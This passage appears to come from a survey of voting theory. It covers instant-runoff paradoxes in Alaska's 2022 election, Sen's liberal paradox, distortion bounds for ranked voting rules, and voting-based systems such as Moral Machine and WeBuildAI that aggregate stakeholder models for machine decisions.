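B has 8 first places, A has 6 and C has 5, so C drops out. Four of C's ballots go to A and one to B, and A wins by 10 to 9. Yet A has the fewest Borda points, 16 to B's 23 and C's 18, and C would have beaten A head to head by 13 to 6. The eight voters who rank B first also prefer C to A, but instant runoff never counts that preference because B stays in until the final round.

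Results this odd are uncommon. In most of the voter models McCune and Wilson tried, instant runoff chose the weakest of three candidates at most 5% of the time, by any of four definitions of "weakest". It can't choose a candidate who would lose to each of the others one-on-one, because the winner has to beat one of them in the last round.

A candidate who would beat each of the others can still lose, and this happened in Alaska in August 2022. The state was holding a special election to fill its only seat in the US House of Representatives after the death of Don Young, who had held it for decades. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), about 190,000 people voted, and it was Alaska's first election with ranked ballots. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. Graham-Squire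 and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, counted the ballots as follows, leaving out write-in candidates:

| Ballots | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 27,053 | Begich | Palin |
| 15,467 | Begich | Peltola |
| 11,290 | Begich | – |
| 34,049 | Palin | Begich |
| 3,652 | Palin | Peltola |
| 21,272 | Palin | – |
| 47,407 | Peltola | Begich |
| 4,645 | Peltola | Palin |
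| 23,747 | Peltola | – |

Peltola had 75,799 first places, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810, so Begich dropped out. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner. Head to head, he would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. He would also have won on Borda points if each candidate got one point for every rival that a ballot ranked lower or left out. Although Palin would have lost to either rival head to head, her candidacy changed the winner from Begich to Peltola.

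The ballots also show a failure of monotonicity, the condition that a winner must not lose because some voters move her up their ballots. Suppose 6,000 of the people who voted only for Palin had put Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have had 52,973 first places and dropped out before Begich. Most of the second choices on her ballots would have gone to him, and he would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. Peltola would have lost if anywhere from 5,164 to 8,407 of Palin's voters had switched in this way. With fewer, Palin would still have reached the last round. With exactly 8,408, Peltola and Begich would have tied, and with more, Peltola would have beaten him.

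The same election contains a no-show paradox, in which people get a better result by not voting. If 6,000 of those who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home, Palin would again have dropped out first. Begich would then have beaten Peltola, the actual winner, by 81,859 to 79,451.

Palin's supporters could have done even better by voting insincerely. If just 2,582 of them had put Begich first, he would have reached the last round and won. They could have thought of this fairly easily, since they could have learned from polls that Palin was likely to lose to Peltola. In November the same three candidates ran for the seat again, along with a fourth who got less than 2%. Graham-Squire and McCune note that Palin still got about 5,000 more first-place votes than Begich, so her supporters don't seem to have changed tactics much. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner,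 and she won by a larger margin.

Other lies need much more information. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, Pat McCarthy beat Shawn Bunney in the last round, after Calvin Goings was eliminated. Goings would have won if between 14,792 and 26,481 of the Bunney supporters who preferred Goings to McCarthy had ranked Goings first. With fewer, Goings would still have been eliminated, and with more, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would still have won. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that voters could hardly plan this, and that instant runoff is open to manipulation in theory but not in practice.

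That paradox is hypothetical, since 6,000 voters were not actually added to Peltola's total, but *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) points out that the reverse may have happened. If Peltola lost a few thousand supporters to Palin late in the campaign, losing them may have won her the seat. The ballots record only people's final rankings, so we can't tell whether this happened.

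### Staying at home and merging groups

Under the Borda count, a voter never gets a worse result by casting an honest ballot than by abstaining. An honest ballot that ranks X over Y adds more points to X than to Y, so if X was winning without it, the ballot can't put Y ahead. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four actions and 25 voters, every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one has a no-show paradox, meaning that in some profile a voter gets a better result by abstaining. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later used a computer solver to lower the number of voters to 12. They also showed that it can't go lower, since some rule of this kind avoids the paradox with four actions and up to 11 voters. With three actions, some of these rules avoid it for any number of voters.

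Like Condorcet's method, instant runoff also fails reinforcement, so two groups that each choose the same action may choose a different one together. Suppose two towns with 13 voters each are choosing among A, B and C:

| | A first | B first | C first | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 6 | 3 | C drops out, its ballots go to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6 |
| South | 4 | 3 | 6 | B drops out, its ballots go to A, and A beats C by 7 to 6 |
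| Both towns | 8 | 9 | 9 | A drops out |

A wins in each town because a different rival drops out first. When the towns vote together, both rivals have more first-place votes than A.

McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, point out that, as a practical consequence, officials can count a plurality or Borda election by adding up each candidate's totals from the polling stations, but under instant runoff they need to know how many ballots had each ranking. Young showed that, given a few uncontroversial conditions, only rules that award points for places satisfy reinforcement.

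McCune and Wilson also searched 416 real instant-runoff elections, reduced to their last three candidates. In 103 of them, the voters could be divided into two groups that would each have elected the same losing candidate. Most of these divisions would group voters who have nothing in common. Of the 304 elections with precinct-level data, only nine could be divided this way along precinct lines.

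### How often the paradoxes occur

Todd and Volić made the largest recent count of majority cycles by looking for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots. Graham-Squire and McCune searched 182 American instant-runoff elections in which nobody had a majority of first-place votes. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, searched 1,079 Scottish elections, all but 30 of which filled several seats at once by a method related to instant runoff.

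| Finding | Elections searched | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 538 American | 2 |
| No Condorcet winner | 1,070 Scottish | 14 |
| No Condorcet winner | 328 Australian | 0 |
| No Condorcet winner | 22,309 online polls | 5,884 |
| Condorcet winner existed but lost | 181 American | 2 |
| More support would make a winner lose | 182 American | 3 |
| Less support would make a loser win | 182 American | 2 |
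| No-show paradox | 182 American | 1 |
| More support would make a winner lose | 1,079 Scottish | 23 |
| Less support would make a loser win | 1,079 Scottish | 17 |
| No-show paradox | 1,079 Scottish | 39 |

Public elections, then, lack a Condorcet winner less than 1% of the time, and some of those cases may be due to ties rather than cycles. The American paradox rates would be even lower if the sample included elections that somebody won in the first round, because these paradoxes can't occur there. But the searches may have missed a few paradoxes, since no program can check every possible change to the ballots.

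The online polls give reason not to apply these figures to small groups. About 26% of them had no Condorcet winner. The polls that did have one averaged 33 ballots and nine options, compared with tens of thousands of voters and about five candidates in the American elections. Ties are more common in small electorates and probably account for many of the polls without a Condorcet winner, but a tie also leaves the group without a clear winner. A committee ranking a long list of actions is more like these polls than like an American city's elections.

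Monotonicity failures are also more likely in close contests. McCune and Graham-Squire cite a theoretical estimate that they occur in up to 51% of nearly tied three-way races. Rare failures can have large effects. In Burlington, Vermont, the city repealed instant runoff after the Condorcet winner lost the 2009 mayoral election.

When a cycle does occur, the choice among the usual rules for resolving it seems to matter little. Todd and Volić applied three of these rules, including Schulze's, to the 16 public elections without a Condorcet winner, and all three agreed except where there were ties. But Todd and Volić's new rule agreed with them in only six of the 16, so the three older rules may agree simply because they are similar.

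By far the most common problem in the American elections was that the winner finished with less than half of all the ballots cast. This happened in 95 of the 182 elections, because many ballots ranked neither of the last two candidates. Peltola's final total was 48.4%. Some cities make this worse by limiting how many candidates a voter may rank. The winner fell short of half in 57 of the 72 elections where such a limit prevented complete rankings, and in 38 of the other 110. In one San Francisco district in 2010, the winner finished with 24.3%.

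### Sen's conflict between unanimity and rights

In 1970 Sen described a paradox that doesn't depend on the method of counting ballots. He asked whether a group can respect unanimous preferences and also leave people a minimum of personal freedom. He defined this minimum as at least two people each having some pair of actions for which their own preference determines the group's.

His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. One man is a prude who would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it.

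| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
| The other man | The prude reads it | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his business, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. The other man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so his reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than another, either because one man has the right to decide or because both men agree. Sen proved that no rule covering every profile can avoid such conflicts.

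Sen responded by limiting unanimity, since both men's preferences are partly about what somebody else reads. Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If the prude insists on his right not to read the book, the other man will read it. The prude likes that outcome least, so he might agree to read the book himself. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights remove some choices from the group's control before it votes, rather than ranking outcomes. Each man then decides for himself what to read, and they still end up with an outcome that both like less than another.

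Nozick's view fits how most groups behave, since committees don't usually vote on what their members read in private. But it means accepting that unanimity can fail. Knowing how strongly the two men feel wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the prude's right to leave the book unread doesn't depend on how much the other man would enjoy making him read it.

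## Since 2006: Measuring what rankings leave out

Sen's example is unusual, because in most group decisions it matters a good deal how much each person stands to gain or lose. Economists had mostly argued about whether anyone can compare one person's gains with another's. In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein assumed that everyone's utilities can be measured on a common scale, and asked how much total utility a group can lose when its voting rule uses only rankings.

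Caragiannis and Procaccia had software agents in mind. They explain that a group of cooperating agents can be sure of finding the action with the highest total utility only if each agent reports all its utilities, which may take more communication than the system allows. Voting takes much less communication. The usual reason for asking people only for rankings is that most would struggle to state their utilities as numbers. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) nevertheless think it reasonable to assume that voters have utilities and that these determine their rankings.

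### The worst case with two actions

The distortion of a voting rule f is the worst-case ratio between the total utility of the best action and that of the action the rule picks:

distortion(f) = the maximum, over all profiles and all utilities that fit them, of (highest total utility of any action) ÷ (total utility of f's winner)

A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always picks the best action. With a distortion of 3, the winner may provide only a third of the utility that the group could have had.

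The ratio has no upper limit unless we assume a limit on how much one person can care. If 99 people slightly prefer X and one person prefers Y, a majority vote picks X no matter how much that person cares, so the loss could be any size. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that without assumptions about utilities, every deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) has unbounded distortion. With many voters, the best lottery without such assumptions ignores the ballots and gives each action the same probability. Researchers therefore usually assume unit-sum utilities, meaning that each person's utilities are zero or more and add up to 1.

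Suppose that 51 people out of 100 prefer X by a hair, and the other 49 care only about Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 51 | just over 0.5 | just under 0.5 |
| Each of the 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.255 | 0.745 |

The majority picks X, although Y has about 2.9 times as much utility. A rule that picked Y from the same rankings could do slightly worse, because X would have 3.1 times as much utility as Y if the 51 cared and the 49 hardly minded. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) points out that with an even split the worst ratio is 3 whichever action wins. The worst ratio for majority voting falls as the majority grows. If a share s of the people prefer X, it is (2 − s)/s, which is 2 for a two-thirds majority and 1.2 for a majority of 90%.

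Tossing a coin is safer still when the vote is close. Each person's utilities for the two actions add up to 1, so everyone's expected utility from the toss is 0.5, and the better action's total utility can be only about 1.5 times the toss's expected total.

We can do the same calculation for the eleven stakeholders, five of whom rank A over B over C, four B over C over A, and two C over A over B:

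| Winner | Action that could be much better | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | 3.4 |
| B | A | 5.5 |
| C | B | 10.75 |

In one of the worst cases for A, its five supporters value all three actions at one third each, B's four supporters care only about B, and C's two supporters care only about C. A's total is then 5/3 and B's is 4 + 5/3. B wins on Borda points, but its worst case is worse than A's, because it has fewer first places and A's supporters may not value it at all. A is the safest single choice by this standard, but that doesn't make it likely to be the best.

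### Ten actions, or a hundred

The worst case gets much worse as the number of actions grows. Under plurality, with n people and m actions, the winner must have at least n/m first places. Each person who ranks it first values it at 1/m or more, because her m utilities add up to 1 and her favourite has the largest. So the winner's total utility is at least n/m × 1/m, or n/m². No action's total can exceed n, because nobody values anything at more than 1. The best action therefore has at most m² times as much utility as the winner, or at most 9 times with three actions and 100 times with ten.

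No deterministic rule can do much better. An example from Anshelevich and colleagues' survey shows why, here with ten actions and 80 people. Eight of the actions are each ranked first by ten people. The other two, P and Q, are each ranked second by 40 people, and people with the same favourite also agree on second place. If the rule picks P or Q, the winner's total could be zero, because everyone might care only about their favourite. Suppose instead that it picks W, one of the eight, and that W's supporters rank Q second. (If they rank P second, we swap the names.) Those ten people might value every action at 0.1, which gives W a total of 1 if nobody else values it. The 40 people who rank P second might value P and their favourite at 0.5 each, which gives P a total of 40 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 21. In general the ratio is at least m(m − 2)/4, so it grows with the square of m, as plurality's upper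 bound does.

The Borda count can pick an action that nobody ranks first. Suppose three people rank four actions as ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. B wins with 6 points, and the others have 4 each, but if each person cares only about her favourite, B's total utility is zero. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that the Borda count's distortion is unbounded for this sort of reason.

A lottery reduces the loss by giving every action some chance of being chosen. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues proposed a lottery that starts with a coin toss. On heads, every action is equally likely to be chosen. On tails, each action's probability is proportional to its harmonic score, which gives 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on.

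The points come from the unit-sum assumption. Someone who ranks an action third can't value it at more than 1/3, because she values two others at least as much. An action's harmonic score is therefore never less than its total utility. If an action has a lot of utility, it has a high score, and the second lottery picks it fairly often. If its score is low, its total utility can't be large, so an equal draw, which gives each person 1/m on average, doesn't do too badly by comparison. The worst ratio is provably at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)). With 100 actions this is about 47, while the best deterministic rule can lose a factor of more than 2,400.

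Boutilier and colleagues also proved that every lottery can fall short of the best possible total by a factor on the order of √m. If the people are divided into √m equal groups, each with a different favourite, at least one of these favourites has a probability of at most 1/√m. If only its supporters care about the result, the expected total is at most 3/√m of what that action would provide. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues found the first rule that matches this order exactly. It relies on choosing a set of actions that represents as many people as possible, because neglecting a large group's favourites can greatly reduce the total if only that group cares.

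### People and actions on a map

In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl limited utilities in another way. They treated people and actions as points in a space and measured how bad an action is for a person by the distance between them. The distance could be miles to a hospital or a difference of political opinion. It only has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. People rank closer actions higher, and the voting rule uses only these rankings. Distortion is the winner's total distance from all the people divided by the lowest such total for any action.

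Suppose that X and Y are a mile apart, half the people prefer each, and the rule picks X. Y's supporters might all live at Y, and X's supporters might all live just on X's side of the midpoint. The average distance is then about 0.75 miles to X and 0.25 miles to Y, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. The guarantee need not get worse as actions are added. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved that the ratio never exceeds 5 under Copeland's rule, which picks the action that wins the most majority contests, and conjectured that some rule achieves 3. According to *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026), Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang lowered the bound to 2 + √5, about 4.24, in 2019, and Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah reached 3 in 2020.

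Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a simpler rule, plurality veto, with the same guarantee. Each action starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing one point from the action they like least among those that still have points, and the last action to run out of points wins. Among the eleven stakeholders, A starts with 5 points, B with 4 and C with 2. Suppose the five who rank A first go first. Two of them remove C's points, and the other three take 3 from B. The four who rank B first then take 4 from A, which leaves A and B with one point each. The last two people remove B's point and then A's, so A wins, as it would if people took turns in any other order.

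The proof that this rule achieves 3 is short. Let W be the winner and O the action with the lowest total cost, and write d for distance. When a person x removes a point, that point came from the first place of some person y, whose favourite we call F. W still has points at that moment, so x likes W at least as much as F. Therefore

d(x, W) ≤ d(x, F) ≤ d(x, O) + d(O, y) + d(y, F) ≤ d(x, O) + 2d(y, O)

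The second step uses the triangle inequality, and the third holds because y's favourite is no further from her than O is. Each person appears once as x and once as y, so adding these inequalities shows that the total distance from people to W is at most three times their total distance to O.

The best guarantee for lotteries is still unknown. In the example with X and Y, a coin toss has an expected distance of 0.5 miles, twice Y's, so no lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2. Researchers conjectured that a lottery could achieve 2, but two teams disproved this, and the lower bound is now about 2.1126. Choosing a random person's favourite guarantees just under 3. A mixture of two lotteries achieved 2.753, and nobody improved on that for more than three years.

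The gap then nearly closed within a few months. In August 2026, *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) and an independent paper by Qilin Ye both reached a bound of 2.5, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) followed that month. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved the best bound so far, 2.1248, in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. They credit the main ideas of their analysis to two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and used a computer program to verify the last part of the proof.

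Their lottery comes from a game in which one player draws two actions from a lottery, an opponent names a third, and a randomly chosen stakeholder picks her favourite of the three. The first player's best lottery already guarantees 7/3, and finding it requires knowing only how often each action is the favourite within each set of three. Cai and colleagues lowered the figure to 2.1248 by generalizing the game.

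They also defend the map. The rule doesn't use anyone's location, so its guarantee has to hold for every map that fits the rankings, and nobody needs to believe in a particular one. This makes the guarantee strongly robust, but every such map still limits how much people can care. By the triangle inequality, a switch from X to Y can't change anyone's distance from the chosen option by more than the distance between X and Y, and this limit is the same for everybody. If a hospital moves two miles, a neighbour without a car may suffer ten times as much hardship as one who drives. Adding up miles ignores that difference in hardship, so the guarantee of 3 applies only to the miles.

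### A few questions about strength

Asking people for their utility for every action may be too demanding. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) studies rules under which each person ranks the actions and then reports her utility for only a few of them.

Asking each person one question reduces the worst-case loss from the order of m² to the order of m. One way is to ask everybody how much she values her favourite action, add up the answers for each favourite, and choose the action with the largest sum. Nobody values the best action more than her own favourite, so all the answers together come to at least the best action's total utility. There are at most m sums, so the largest is at least 1/m of the total of all the answers. In the 51–49 example, X's supporters would report about 25.5 in total and Y's 49, so Y would win.

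Anshelevich and colleagues report that asking each person on the order of log m questions, where m is the number of actions, reduces the loss to the order of √m, which ordinal rules can achieve only with lotteries. Asking on the order of log² m questions reduces the loss to a constant that doesn't depend on m. For a thousand actions, log m is about 10 and log² m is about 100 (using base 2), but these are only growth rates, so the actual numbers of questions could be several times larger.

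These results require the answers to be on a common scale, because the rule adds them, but each person's utilities don't have to sum to 1. The gamble method can't provide such answers because it gives everyone's favourite a utility of 1. So the first question, despite its strong theoretical results, is the one that Robbins thought nobody could answer scientifically.

Ratios are easier to defend. In the map setting, Ben Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Wennan Zhu supposed that the rule knows how many times further each person is from one action than from another. The people halfway between X and Y would report a ratio of about 1, and those living at Y would report an enormous one, which makes Y the obvious choice. Together with the limits that *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists for rules with less information than full rankings, this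 gives a rough price list:

| What the rule uses | Lottery allowed? | Best guarantee known |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins each majority contest | Yes | 4 |
| The size of each majority | Yes | 3 |
| Full rankings | No | 3 |
| Full rankings | Yes | 2.1248 |
| Full rankings and ratios of distances | No | 2 |

Cooperating software agents can express how strongly they care through an ordinary vote. Caragiannis and Procaccia study embeddings, their term for ways of translating utilities into ballots. Under plurality, for instance, an agent could vote for each action with a probability equal to its utility for that action. In the 51–49 example, 51 of the agents would each toss a coin to choose their vote, and Y would get about 74 or 75 of the 100 votes.

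People with a stake in the result have less reason to answer honestly. Anshelevich and colleagues' survey describes work on lotteries that give nobody an incentive to lie, and its main conclusion is that essentially the best of them use only rankings. This is one of the better arguments for ranked ballots. Asking how strongly people care can prevent large losses if they answer honestly, but a group that can't count on honesty has little to gain from asking.

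### Normalizing is also comparing

Making everyone's utilities add up to 1 is itself a comparison between people, although distortion was meant to measure what we lose by not comparing how strongly they care. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes valid interpersonal comparisons, which not every setting allows, and they defend the unit-sum assumption as a way to give people equal weight.

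The size of the loss depends heavily on which assumption is used. The main alternative is unit-range utilities, the 0-to-1 scales of relative utilitarianism. With only two actions, each person then has a utility of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. In the 51–49 example, X has 51 units in total and Y has 49, so the majority vote loses nothing. Under the earlier assumption it loses almost two thirds, although researchers describe both assumptions as mild.

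The ratio also depends on where zero is. If we add 1 to every utility in the example, the averages become 1.255 and 1.745. Y is still ahead by 0.49, but the ratio drops from 2.9 to 1.4. So measuring distortion requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) similarly points out that two derivations of relative utilitarianism assume a meaningful lowest point, though neither assumes that utilities are comparable between people. One of them does this by requiring a list of actions wide enough to include everyone's best and worst possibilities.

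In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) collects the usual defences of normalizing utilities, such as giving everyone an equal say and stopping people from inflating their numbers. He also mentions that without normalization researchers could prove very few useful guarantees, a reason he calls somewhat "self-serving".

He then adds a defence that avoids comparing people. If a rule always achieves at least a third of the highest possible total of normalized utilities, no other outcome can give everybody more than three times the utility they get from the rule's choice, because the total would then exceed the maximum. This guarantee holds whatever units people use, since multiplying one person's utilities by 10 doesn't change whether an outcome triples them.

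The argument is correct, but it proves very little about choosing a single action. If somebody ranks the winner first, no other action can make everybody better off, let alone three times better off. Plurality always picks such a winner, so it meets that standard without any theory of distortion. The new guarantee doesn't protect the 49 people who care only about Y, and they were the reason to worry about X. The guarantee is more useful for problems such as dividing goods, where an allocation can be bad for everyone at once.

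Another reply is to change the goal. Ebadian and colleagues also consider the product of people's utilities, which, as in Nash's bargaining rule, needs a zero for each person but no common unit. They give a lottery whose worst-case loss, measured by the geometric mean of people's utilities, is on the order of log m, and they prove that no rule based on rankings can do better.

### Worst cases and typical cases

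A worst case can be extremely unlikely, because it requires everybody on one side to care a great deal while everybody on the other side hardly cares. Worst-case analysis doesn't measure how often that happens.

Boutilier and colleagues also studied the average case. If each person's utilities for the actions are drawn independently from the same range, with every value equally likely, then the Borda count has the highest expected total utility of any rule that uses only rankings, even though its distortion is unlimited. The best number of points for each place is the average utility of the actions people rank there, and under this assumption those averages are equally spaced, as Borda's points are. Plurality does better in the worst case only because ranking an action first guarantees that it has a little utility, while ranking it second guarantees none, which seems a poor reason to discard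 the rest of the ballot.

They then tested the Borda count on simulated groups, with 1,000 random sets of utilities for each group size. The best action had less than 1% more utility than the Borda winner on average, and never more than 10%. They also tested it on ratings from Jester, a website where people rate jokes, treating as utilities the ratings of the eight most-rated jokes by the 50,699 users who had rated all eight. Over 406 test groups of 100 users each, the Borda count lost less than 0.9% on average and about 10% at worst. Giving one point to each of a person's top three jokes did slightly worse, with an average loss of 1.13% and a worst loss of about 15%.

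These figures are less impressive than they look. In the simulation with 100 people and ten actions, every action's average utility is close to 0.5, so the best action beats one picked blindly by only about 9%, and the Borda count achieves most of that small gain. The jokes are better evidence because the ratings are real, but the experiment treats one user's 8 as equal to another's, and the groups were random strangers with little at stake. Boutilier and colleagues call the results limited and "merely suggestive". The worst case may be the more relevant figure for a town where 49 people would lose their homes, since such a town is not much like a random sample of people rating jokes.

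## Since 2016: Models of stakeholders vote on a machine's action

All the voting rules described so far need people to hand in ballots. That is impossible when a driverless car's brakes fail and it has a fraction of a second to act, and impractical when a charity has to decide where to send a hundred food donations in a day. The available actions are also rarely the same twice, so ballots from earlier decisions usually can't be reused.

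In 2016 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues suggested that voting theory could help machines make ethical decisions. A year later Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggested that models of people's moral values could vote in their place. Each stakeholder answers some questions in advance, and a program uses her answers to fit a model that predicts how she would rank any set of actions. When a decision comes up, the models rank the available actions and a voting rule combines their rankings.

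### The Moral Machine system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the answers of 1,303,778 people. The answers came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. The system works in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. A session on the website has 13 dilemmas, and the visitors made 18,254,285 choices in total, or about 14 each.
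2. Fit a model for each person. Twenty-three numbers describe each outcome. They cover how many characters of each of 20 types would die (a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog, for example), the total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The model gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum is the person's average utility for the outcome.
3. Average the weights of all 1.3 million people to get a single model.
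4. When the car faces a dilemma, work out each outcome's utility from the averaged weights and choose the highest.

The system is meant as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds a random error to each utility, drawn from the same bell curve for everyone. A person chooses one outcome over another 84% of the time if its average utility is 1 unit higher, and 98% of the time if it is 2 units higher.

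### Why the choice of rule stops mattering

The fourth step seems to involve no voting. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this with a theorem. If a single model of this kind describes the whole population, the action with the highest average utility wins or ties for first under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all actions alike, and never makes an action do worse because it moved up someone's ballot. Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule all meet these conditions.

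To see why, suppose that A has a higher average utility than B. The random errors have the same spread for both, so when one turns out high and the other low, A is more likely to be the high one. A ranking with A above B is therefore at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. For example, with three actions, ABC is at least as common as BAC, ACB as BCA, and CAB as CBA.

Suppose a rule picked B and not A. In each of these pairs, take the surplus ballots with A above B and swap the two actions on them. B moves up and A moves down, so B must still win and A must still lose. But the new profile is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats actions alike would have to pick A and not B. This is a contradiction, so if B wins, A must win too.

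Under instant runoff, an action can lose because it moved up in some rankings, so this proof doesn't cover that rule. Instant runoff still agrees with the other rules here, because A has at least as many first-place votes as B no matter which other actions have been eliminated.

The theorem assumes a lot, since no single model of the kind it covers could produce the eleven stakeholders' rankings. Four of them rank B over C over A and nobody ranks A over C over B, so B can't have a lower average utility than A. But five rank A over B over C and nobody ranks B over A over C, so A can't have a lower average utility than B either. Such a model can't produce any other majority cycle, because its majorities always follow the average utilities.

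A population whose members have different weights can have cycles, so the theorem applies only after the third step replaces them with one average person. The voting rules give the same result because the averaging has removed the disagreements between people.

### Averaging people

Averaging everyone's weights gives the same result as averaging their utilities, because each utility is a weighted sum. The Moral Machine system is therefore closer to Harsanyi's weighted sum than to Borda's points, although it starts from choices between two outcomes. It needs a common unit, and uses the size of the random errors. Someone who always spares the young therefore gets a larger weight for age than someone who wavers, and has more influence on the average.

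A person may answer consistently because she cares, or because she follows a simple rule without much thought. With 23 weights and about 14 answers, a model can usually reproduce all of her answers. Multiplying all her weights by ten would then fit the answers even better, so the answers put no upper limit on the size of her weights, and any limit has to come from the fitting procedure.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues used 289 people's comparisons of patients to set priorities in a system for kidney exchanges. Noothigattu and colleagues raise a related objection to this system. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

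They tested the second and third steps of their system separately. For the second, they simulated 20 voters with known weights, fitted models to the voters' answers, and checked whether the fitted and true weights gave the same Borda winner among five actions. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases with 30 answers per voter, and in 92.4% with 100. The website's visitors gave far fewer answers. Later work by Richard Kim and colleagues improved predictions by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that everybody's answers help to fit each person's model.

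To test the averaging, they compared the averaged model with a Borda count on rankings drawn from the individual models, using 3,000 dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two outcomes to choose from, and 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging does little damage if the individual models are right. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen, so the test can't show whether either method matches their choices. Many of the dilemmas may also be easy, since most people would rather save five pedestrians than one, so overall agreement could be high even if the averaged model is often wrong on the contested ones.

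Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton examined the contested cases in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They imagined a population split into a majority and a minority, where members of the same group have the same weights, and asked how often the averaged model sides with the minority when the two groups disagree. They found that the minority wins a smaller share of these disputes than its share of the population, and that the gap grows as the groups' values diverge.

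Some geometry shows why. We can draw each group's weights as an arrow of the same length, with a small angle between the arrows if the groups nearly agree and 180 degrees if they want exactly opposite things. The averaged model is an arrow between the two. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority's share of the disputes is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

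| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| Almost 0° | 30% |
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 180° | None |

The majority can do better still by misreporting its weights. Because it makes up more than half of the average, it can always exaggerate its differences from the minority until the average produces exactly the decisions it wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

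This is a serious objection to averaging, but the minority does no better under ordinary majority voting. If two such groups vote on each dilemma separately, the 30% lose every time, even when everyone votes honestly. Feffer and colleagues discuss drawing one person at random for each decision instead and following that person's model. The minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, but the car would sometimes act on a view that almost everybody rejects.

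### Dividing up donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers choose where each donation goes, and on a busy day one might place more than 100. Seventy percent of the food was going to 20% of the organisations, and the charity wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more fairly without sending volunteers on long drives. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building one with the people involved, as they describe in *WeBuildAI*.

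They had 23 individual models: three from the charity's staff, eight from organisations that receive food, six from volunteers and six from donors. The models used eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the neighbourhood an organisation serves, the number of its clients and the time since its last donation. The researchers took these factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders.

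Participants first made 40 to 50 choices about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The researchers used these choices to fit the same kind of model as in the Moral Machine system. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each factor. Thirteen then made another 50 to 100 choices, because writing a rule had often clarified their views. One volunteer realised that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter.

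Fifteen people stayed to the end and chose between their two models without being told which was which. Ten picked the model fitted to their answers, and five picked the rule they had written. Fourteen of the fifteen also completed a test of 50 new questions. The fitted models predicted 83% of their answers on average, and the written rules predicted 78%. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%.

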